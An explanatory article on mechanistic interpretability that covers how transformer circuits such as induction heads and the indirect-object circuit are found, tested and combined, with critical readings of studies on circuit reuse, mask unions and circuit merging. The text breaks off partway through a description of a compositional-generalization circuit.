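# How circuits in a neural network combine to produce complex behaviour

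## What a circuit is and how circuits connect

A language model has to do several things to answer the request "Explain to a ten-year-old why we have seasons". It has to recall that the Earth's axis is tilted, and connect that tilt to longer days and a higher sun in summer. It also has to put these points in an order that a child can follow, and choose words and comparisons that suit a ten-year-old.

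Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, step by step, what trained neural networks compute. Its researchers have explained a good number of smaller jobs, such as recalling a capital city, adding two numbers or choosing a rhyme. For each of these, they have identified a circuit, which is a set of parts inside the model that performs the job. Having a circuit for every job in the seasons request would not be enough to explain how the model produces the answer, because researchers would still have to find out how the recalled fact reaches the causal step and how the listener's age changes the wording of both.

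Connections of that kind run through the transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, so its construction comes first.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each token position, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. The vector starts as a code for the token. Each layer of the network computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector.

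A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which work side by side, copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a bank of neurons that processes the information within a single position. If $h$ stands for the residual stream, one layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\mathrm{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this work, which was done at the AI company Anthropic.

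The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single head uses a small slice of it, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write into separate slices and never affect each other. Whatever a head writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. Space is still scarce, because there are far more neurons than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

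After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities and outputs one token, which completes one forward pass. The model appends the token to the text and runs again, so an answer of 200 words takes more than 200 passes. A later pass can use only the text so far and the vectors that the model computed at earlier positions, which attention heads can still read. Any information that coordinates a whole explanation must therefore be in the text or in those vectors.

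### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers need a unit of content to describe what one component passes to another. Individual neurons work badly as this unit because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so most current work uses features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines a feature as a structure in the network's activity, often a direction. The structure's strength must predict whether a concept is present, and changing that strength must change the model's behaviour towards the concept. For example, a feature for Texas should be strong when the text is about Texas, and strengthening it should push the output towards Texas. Even when researchers find one such direction, the model may also represent the concept elsewhere.

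The usual explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron. It can instead represent each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Such a space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, so the model can fit in more concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons for all of them.

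A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Researchers can draw it as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or features and whose arrows show information passing between them. They look for circuits at two scales. A task circuit describes what certain parts generally do across many prompts of one kind, such as hundreds of sentences that all end in a name. It comes from averaging over those prompts and usually consists of heads and MLPs. A prompt circuit describes what happened on a single input, and its nodes are usually features.

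### How attention heads combine

An attention head does two separable things: it selects positions to read from, and it copies something from them. At each position it computes three short vectors from the residual stream, a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are its attention pattern. It then adds up the values, weighted in this way, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. For a current position $i$ and a source position $j$ with residual-stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the match score is

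$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j,$$

and what the head copies from position $j$ is $W_O W_V x_j$, where the four matrices $W$ are fixed by training. Queries and keys settle where the head reads; values settle what it moves.

In a model with a single attention layer, no head can use another head's output. Elhage and colleagues studied such models without MLPs and found that each head works roughly like a table of three-token patterns, each made up of an earlier source token, the current token, and the token to predict. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it scores the pair (keep, in) separately from the pair (keep, mind) and cannot score all three words together.

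With a second layer, a head can read what an earlier head has written. This can happen at any of its three inputs:

- In query composition, the earlier head has written at the current position and so changes what the later head looks for. If it has copied the subject of the sentence to the current word, the later head can search for other mentions of that subject.
- In key composition, the earlier head has written at a source position and so changes where the later head finds a match. A name that now carries a record of the title before it can match a search for that title.
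- In value composition, the earlier head has again written at a source position, but the later head copies that material onward. If an adjective has left its mark on the noun it describes, a head that reads the noun can carry the adjective along.

Value composition makes two heads act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if each head reads from one token back, the pair reads from two tokens back. Query and key composition cannot be reduced to a single head in this way, because the earlier head's output changes the later head's attention pattern.

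Elhage and colleagues also gave a way to measure the strength of each link from the trained weights. For key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines a head's query and key matrices, $W_{OV}$ combines its output and value matrices, and the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. A high score means that head 2 is sensitive to the directions in which head 1 writes. In the two-layer model that they took apart, they reported substantial composition of one type only, key composition, and it linked a single first-layer head to a few heads in the second layer. Most heads combined with nothing. (They later attached a correction to the diagram of these scores, which a bug in their software had distorted.) A separate experiment that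 removed the effect of value composition barely changed the model's performance, which fits that picture for value composition, though it has no bearing on the other two.

### The induction head

The few second-layer heads that did combine all performed the same job, which has become the standard example of a circuit. Given a sequence of the form "A B … A", they predict B. For example, if a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and reaches "Aunt" again, they raise the probability of "Sally". Elhage and colleagues called them induction heads.

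An induction head depends on a partner in an earlier layer, the previous-token head. The two do their work in this order:

1. At the position of B, the previous-token head reads one position back and writes a record of A into B's residual stream. The vector at B now contains, in effect, "B, preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A, and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. The key at B includes the record of A, so it matches. This is key composition.
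3. The induction head copies B from that position to the current one and raises B's logit.

The induction head alone carries the token B to the output. The previous-token head adds the mark that the induction head uses to find B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer cannot do this because the vectors at B and at the second A start with no information in common, so nothing could direct a head from one to the other.

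Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about ordinary language could not help there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined induction heads by this behaviour. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

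A language model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it can draw on more context. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of this gain. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appear during a short phase early in training, and the gain from context rises sharply in the same phase. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the sharp rise shifted to that time too. They considered their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models with MLPs.

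*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another type of induction head, found in larger models, that copies whole words and their meanings, whereas the original type copies single tokens. The two types work in parallel. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

### Ablation, patching and the tests of a circuit

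The evidence for claims like these comes from intervening on the model. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how much worse the model does. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation of induction heads in three language models, which were given sequences of artificial tokens and had to pick up the pattern from context. With all induction heads set to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. This control matters because damaging enough heads of any kind would presumably hurt a model.

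Ablation shows that a component is needed without showing what it carries. Activation patching is better suited to that. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, say a question about France and the same question about Italy, and inserts an internal value from the Italy run into the France run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched component carried the information about the country. In symbols, the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

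$$s_S(x) = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}),$$

where $F$ is some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Path patching applies the same idea to a single connection: one later component receives the replaced value while all the others receive the original. This makes it the more direct tool for questions about composition. A head may matter for an answer and still have no influence on the particular head that a researcher suspects it of directing.

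Researchers commonly apply three tests to a candidate circuit. The tests come from a 2022 study of how a small model completes sentences with a name. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average score on the task, $F(C)$ the score with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $F(\varnothing)$ the score with everything ablated.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's output. Researchers often report it as a share:

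$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}.$$

If the full model prefers the right answer by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.4, and the fully ablated model by 1, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 80%. Barez and colleagues list several ratios of this form and warn that these ratios can exceed 1 or fall below 0 and become erratic when the denominator is small.

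A circuit is complete if it includes every component the model uses for the behaviour. To test this, a researcher removes the same group of components from the circuit and from the full model. The two scores should stay close whichever group is removed. The test can reveal missing backup components, which do nothing while the main ones work and take over when those fail. A circuit without the backups can be perfectly faithful and still incomplete. Checking every possible group is impractical, because even a circuit of 20 heads has more than a million. Some later work, including the survey by Barez and colleagues, uses "completeness" more loosely to mean how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for.

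Minimality is the reverse requirement, that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each component, there should be some situation, perhaps with other components already removed, in which removing it noticeably changes the score. Without this test, the whole network would count as a circuit for everything it does.

### How an attribution graph is built

A circuit made of heads and MLPs shows which parts of the model matter, but often little about the concepts they handle. Attribution graphs address this by showing which features influenced which others as the model produced one output token for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method with a small 18-layer model. In one example, the prompt names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket with the letter N, which the model completes with "DAG".

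The researchers first build a replacement model. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of all the MLPs while using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training the transcoder to use few features at a time tends to make them interpretable. The imitation is rough. On a test set that excluded the easiest predictions, the largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

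The researchers then correct the imitation for the prompt they are studying. Wherever its MLP outputs differ from the real ones, they add the difference back as an error node, so the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much of the computation the features missed.

Attention gets simpler treatment. The researchers record the attention patterns of the original model on the prompt and hold them fixed, along with the scaling factors that the network uses to keep its vectors at a standard size. With these frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear, and each arrow in the graph has a definite weight:

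$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of its connection to the target. The arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input. The price is that the graph shows what information moved between positions and leaves out why the heads moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted on the attention patterns, where their method could not see it.

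Even for a short prompt, such a graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. At the default settings, it keeps about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers use their judgement to label each feature from the texts that activate it and to group features with related meanings and similar roles. For the acronym, the grouped graph shows three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for outputting that word's first letter in the right place, and these together promote "DAG".

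Everything so far describes the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers suppress a group of features in it, typically by setting their activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. They then check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before running these checks. They put most trust in changes to the model's output, because their technique guarantees that some of the internal effects will match the graph, so those effects can't count as evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the method for models whose weights anyone can download.

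A few months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a way to explain why a head attends where it does, which earlier graphs had left out. A head's match score is a product of the query side and the key side, so they wrote it as a sum of terms, one for each pair of features, to see which pairs produced the match. They tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The old graph had shown only an arrow from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", without showing why the model attended there.

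The new analysis found heads doing both jobs of the induction circuit. One set of heads moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activated a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Other heads, at the second "Aunt", attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads made up for the ones they had disabled. In this commercial model, the heads therefore match tokens by meaning as well as by repetition, and many heads share the work that two can do in a toy model.

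### Ways of combining

Query, key and value composition describe links between single heads. Larger circuits, with MLPs and many heads in them, combine in ways that need broader names:

- Reuse: the same components serve in the circuits for different tasks.
- Chaining: the output of one circuit is the input of the next, as when a model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.
- Parallel work: several circuits process the same input separately, and their contributions meet in the answer.
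- Steering: one circuit determines what another does with its material, for example whether it returns a word's synonym or its opposite.
- Opposition: one circuit suppresses the output of another, and the behaviour depends on which is stronger.
- Planning: the model represents a word well before it is due, and that representation shapes the words leading up to it.
- Broadcast: a circuit writes its result in a form that many other circuits can read.

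## Circuits reused and joined: name completion, coloured objects and string editing

An induction circuit can consist of just two heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. At the time, they knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They also introduced the three circuit tests described above, and most later studies of how circuits overlap or combine build on their work.

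### Completing a sentence with a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. A simple rule is enough to get the answer: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that the heads carry out this rule in stages, each at a particular word:

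1. At "went", previous-token heads write a record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, together with the position of the earlier mention. Induction heads produce a similar signal at the same word, by way of the record on "went".
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and bring the repeat signal to the end of the sentence.
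4. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output. The signal from the S-inhibition heads changes their queries so that they attend less to either "John", which leaves "Mary" with most of their attention.

Two other groups of attention heads act on the output. Negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, because a confident mistake produces a high loss during training. Backup name movers take over when the main name movers fail.

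This circuit uses all three kinds of composition between heads. The induction heads find "went" through key composition, and the S-inhibition heads pick up the repeat signal through value composition and redirect the name movers through query composition. Unusually, the induction heads here signal to later heads that a name has already appeared, and where, rather than predicting the next token.

The researchers found the stages by working backwards from the output with path patching. They took the replacement values from runs on sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Three late heads stood out because replacing their direct contribution to the logits sharply reduced Mary's lead. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions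 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then patched the paths into the three heads' queries, found four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards in the same way.

This account is substantially incomplete because Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLPs. The model could still do the task after they removed any single MLP except the first, but not after they removed all the MLPs following the first. The heads must therefore depend on MLP processing that the circuit diagram leaves out. The circuit also failed the hardest of the researchers' own tests.

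### The same heads in a coloured-objects task

A detailed account of how a model handles one kind of sentence is of limited use if the model has a separate mechanism for every other kind, because the full set of circuits would then be no easier to understand than the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the name-completion circuit in a task with quite different wording. They used GPT-2 Medium, a larger model of the same family, and first confirmed that it contains a version of the original circuit.

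The new task describes three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example comes first to show the model that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours on the table but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

The first and last steps matched those of name completion. Duplicate-token and induction heads detected that "pencil" in the question had occurred before, and mover heads copied a colour to the output. The middle step differed. Name completion uses inhibition heads to direct the movers away from the repeated name, whereas the colour task uses content-gatherer heads, which bring "pencil" and "colour" to the end of the prompt and so direct the movers towards the right answer. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the relevant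 words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what a random choice among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the tracing, which gave 32 heads across the two tasks. Both tasks used 25 of them, or 78%. The other seven were three inhibition heads and a negative mover used only in name completion, and three content gatherers used only in the colour task.

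The four heads from name completion were active in the colour task too, but to no good effect. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong, and the negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is idle. The researchers intervened by forcing these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, half to each:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
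|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to know which colours were wrong, so the jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than the effect on the later mover heads. On prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the movers now attended less to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer. The researchers had not directly changed the movers, which responded to the inhibition heads as they do in name completion. This suggests that the inhibition heads and movers form a unit that works in both tasks.

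Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model didn't use its inhibition heads properly without help because those heads run too early. The main content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object the question concerns may not be complete when the inhibition heads run. If so, the model has every part the task requires and fails only because of their timing.

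These results date from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers traced the circuits largely by hand in models that were already old. Later work has narrowed what one can conclude from the 78% overlap. Merullo and colleagues patched only the paths between attention heads, so MLPs could not count towards it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits that included both attention heads and MLPs, across several models and tasks. It found that MLP blocks made up the vast majority of what different tasks shared, while attention heads were mainly in the parts specific to one task. The two tasks Merullo and colleagues chose both require the model to pick one of several earlier words and copy it, so they may share more heads than most pairs of tasks do.

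The measured overlap between circuits also depends on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a small transformer and compared the ten top-ranked heads in each. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. The connections between components overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline, so two circuits can share top-ranked heads and still be connected differently.

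Another difficulty is that the usual procedure for finding circuits takes a set of prompts and returns a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model processes every prompt in the set the same way. If the model used one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, the procedure would still return only one circuit.

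### Ten string operations and a mask for each

Combining two circuits to do a third task is different from sharing parts between them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried combining circuits in *Circuit Compositions*, using a dataset called PCFG SET, whose ten operations rearrange strings of symbols. The operations are simple and closely related, so it is easy to say which ones should have something in common.

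They trained an encoder-decoder transformer with 58 million parameters on about 83,000 examples, which included nested operations. Its six encoder layers read the whole input, and its six decoder layers write the output one token at a time while attending to the encoder's result. The table lists each operation and the model's accuracy on it.

| Operation | Input | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
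| copy | A B C D | A B C D | 100% |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D | 99.9% |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A | 98.9% |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A | 99.6% |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A | 99.2% |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D | 84.8% |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B | 83.2% |
| remove_first | A B, C D | C D | 97.5% |
| remove_second | A B, C D | A B | 99.9% |

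For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's output. A unit here is a single number in the output of an attention or MLP module. A mask assigns 1 to every unit in the circuit and 0 to every other unit, which then has to take a fixed average value. With so many units, nobody can try every mask. The researchers used continuous sparsification, which starts with adjustable gates and gradually forces them fully open or shut. It minimises

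$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y^{M}, y^{m}\big) + \lambda\,\lVert \sigma(\beta s)\rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(\beta s)\odot z_x + \big(1-\sigma(\beta s)\big)\odot \tilde z .$$

Training leaves the model's own weights fixed and learns one number in $s$ for each unit, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a gate between 0 and 1. The gate sets how much of the unit's value $z$ comes from its actual activity $z_x$ and how much from its average $\tilde z$ over prompts for that operation ($\odot$ multiplies unit by unit). The first term of the loss is the cross-entropy between the full model's output probabilities $y^M$ and those of the masked model $y^m$, which penalises any mismatch. The second term adds up the gates, which penalises larger circuits. As $\beta$ rises during training, the gates move towards 0 or 1, and at the end the circuit keeps the units whose number in $s$ is positive.

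The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit kept in the circuit, and the circuit's size depends heavily on it. For copy, the researchers chose a setting that kept 13% of the units and gave a faithfulness of 0.94. A lower penalty kept 30% and gave 0.999. Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). "The copy circuit" is therefore one of a range of possible circuits, in which the larger ones match the model more closely.

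To check that the method finds the right units, Mondorf and colleagues applied it to models whose circuits they already knew. They wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap, and used a compiler called Tracr to turn them into transformer weights. The method recovered every neuron of the copy, reverse and swap circuits. The compiled echo program got only 42% of its answers right, and the extracted circuit reproduced this flawed behaviour. The results are encouraging, but compiled models are tiny and clean. A trained network may spread one job over many units or do it in several ways, in which case there is no single correct circuit to recover.

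In the trained model, all ten circuits reproduced their own operation with faithfulness of at least 0.90. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other operations. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy; the repeat circuit copied correctly 90% of the time. The copy circuit, which was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, could not echo, repeat or swap. Its faithfulness on swap was 0.64 overall, but only because copied and swapped strings match everywhere except at the ends, where its faithfulness was 0.01.

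Overlap in units was a poor guide to what a circuit could do. Mondorf and colleagues measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with one another, yet they did worse on one another's tasks than many circuits with less overlap. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. The prepend circuit kept 39% of all units, and two random circuits of that size would score about 0.24.

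### Joining two masks

The union of two masks keeps every unit that either mask keeps. Units outside both still need a fixed value, and Mondorf and colleagues took it from the first circuit's operation:

$$z_i = \begin{cases}\tilde z_i^{\,T_1} & \text{if } m_i^{T_1}=0 \text{ and } m_i^{T_2}=0,\\ z_{x,i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A toy network with six units, and invented values, shows what this does:

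| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activity on the present input | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average over repeat prompts | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average over reverse prompts | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Repeat circuit alone | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Union with repeat first | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
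| Union with reverse first | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Of the four units that at least one mask keeps, the masks share one, so their overlap is 0.25. Adding the reverse mask to the repeat circuit changes only unit 4, which can now respond to the input instead of being fixed at 2. (In a real network, that change would also affect units in later layers.) Putting reverse first also changes units 3 and 6, although neither belongs to either circuit. The order in which the researcher names the circuits therefore matters, but only because it determines which averages are used for the units that neither circuit keeps.

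In the trained model, some unions performed operations that neither circuit could manage alone. Others lost operations that one of the two had performed well:

| Union, first circuit named first | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat and reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap and reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap and repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
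| repeat and reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap and reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap and repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse and echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

Mondorf and colleagues take the gains as a sign of some modularity in the network. However, the unions do not run one operation on the result of the other. The most striking result is the 78% on echo, but no series of repeats and reversals can produce an echo. Starting from four symbols, repeating and reversing give strings of four, eight, sixteen and so on, and an echo has five. Swaps and reversals cannot produce a shift either, because they always leave A and D at the ends of the string, while shifting puts B first.

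A better explanation is that adding units to a mask restores part of the full model, and with it some abilities that the mask had removed. The full model already performs all ten operations, and a mask disables most of it. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that adding the second circuit may shift the network's activity into a region where the model can carry out another operation it has learned. A test of whether the second circuit contributes more than any extra units would have to compare it with the same number of units chosen at random from the same layers.

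The losses may come from the averages used to freeze units. Averaging over repeat prompts removes whatever varies between them and preserves whatever stays the same, which could include the instruction to repeat. A unit frozen at such an average would keep passing that instruction to the rest of the network, even when the input contains a different one. The union of swap and repeat had its frozen units set to averages from swap prompts, which would explain why it still swapped correctly 84% of the time but could no longer repeat at all.

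The union of two masks also does not record the order of operations. Reversing A B C and then shifting the result gives B A C, while shifting first and then reversing gives A C B, but the union contains the same units in both cases. The network's layers partly constrain the order, since a later layer cannot feed an earlier one within a forward pass, but the mask does not show which units passed information to each other or what they passed.

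### Unions for two-step arithmetic

A sum such as (61 − 45) × 45 does need one result to feed the next step, because the model has to find 16 before it can multiply. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, extracted one circuit for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a third for two-step sums. They then asked how many of the highest-scoring connections in the union of the first two also ranked highest in the two-step circuit:

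| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Add/subtract and multiply/divide | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Add/subtract and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union comes closest, and the researchers conclude that it can stand in for the two-step circuit. The control rows support this only weakly, because they compare single-task circuits with each other. A fairer test would have compared the two-step circuit with a union of circuits for two unrelated tasks. Among the top 1,000 connections, more than half of those in the two-step circuit are missing from the union. Some of the missing connections may carry the 16 to the multiplication.

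The researchers also used the union to guide fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that it adds to each layer. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave larger matrices to the five layers where the circuit's connections changed most. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 0.9% of the two-step sums. Fine-tuning raised this to 67.2% when they chose the layers using the two-step circuit, 65.5% when they used the union and 62.3% when they chose at random. Ordinary LoRA reached 64.7% with more than twice as many trainable parameters. The union therefore helped in choosing which layers should get larger matrices, with a gain of about three points over random layers, but the experiment didn't test whether the union could solve the sums by itself.

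### From 39 speech sounds to syllables

Joining circuits by union gets harder as their number grows. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) worked with HuBERT, a transformer trained on speech. For each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants, they extracted a circuit that detects whether a syllable contains that sound. They note that earlier work had joined two GPT-2 circuits by simple union and largely kept the abilities of both, but union failed badly for the speech circuits.

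They give two reasons. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser one dominated any pair. To balance them, the researchers multiplied each circuit's mask in a given weight matrix by

$$\frac{\big(d_1 d_2 \cdots d_N\big)^{1/N}}{d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the fraction of that matrix that circuit $i$ keeps, and they capped very large and very small factors. With densities of 2% and 18%, the numerator is 6%, so the sparse circuit counts three times as much and the dense one a third as much. The other problem is interference: a weight that one circuit needs can spoil the work of another. The researchers therefore went through the matrices one at a time, from input to output. They merged the two masks for a matrix only if neither circuit's score for recognising its sound fell by more than 0.02, and otherwise left them separate.

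To join more than two circuits, they merged them in pairs, then merged the pairs into fours, and so on. If four circuits could not share a matrix, two of them could still share it, as before. The merged circuits scored 81.8% at naming one of 15 vowels, compared with 82.3% for the separate circuits and 86.4% for the complete HuBERT model.

The researchers then assembled a recogniser for whole syllables. It needs one more circuit, a gate, to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The vowel and consonant modules each identify a sound, and the recogniser puts the two sounds in the order given by the gate. It got 64.8% of syllables right with merged circuits and 66.0% with separate ones. Almost all the matrices (99.5%) were shared by at least two circuits, but only 30.3% were shared by all of them.

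The gate and template that the researchers supplied made syllable recognition possible. Wei and colleagues present it as a new ability because none of the 39 circuits could do it alone, but merging the circuits did not create it, since the separate circuits do the job slightly better. The vowel module never uses the consonant module's output, so the two answers only have to be put in the right order. The merging supports a narrower conclusion, that dozens of circuits can share most of their components with little loss of accuracy, provided someone checks each merger.

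### What a union leaves out

In all these combinations, the coordination came from outside the circuits or remained unexplained. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, found a circuit whose steps and their order are visible. Their model is a small encoder-decoder with two layers on each side and eight heads in each attention layer. Every prompt defines a few symbols and functions by example, then asks a question that combines them. For example, a prompt might show that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "A S D" yields "pink red", then ask for "B S A". S evidently swaps its two arguments, so the answer is "red blue". The model solved 98% of 2,000 new problems, including combinations of symbols and functions that had not occurred in training.

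The circuit works by attaching position numbers to the colours and matching them:

1. In the examples, each symbol attends to its copy in the question and picks up its position there. A comes third in "B S A", so the A in "A is red" acquires the label "third".
2. Each colour attends to its own symbol and takes over the label. Red is now "third" and blue "first".
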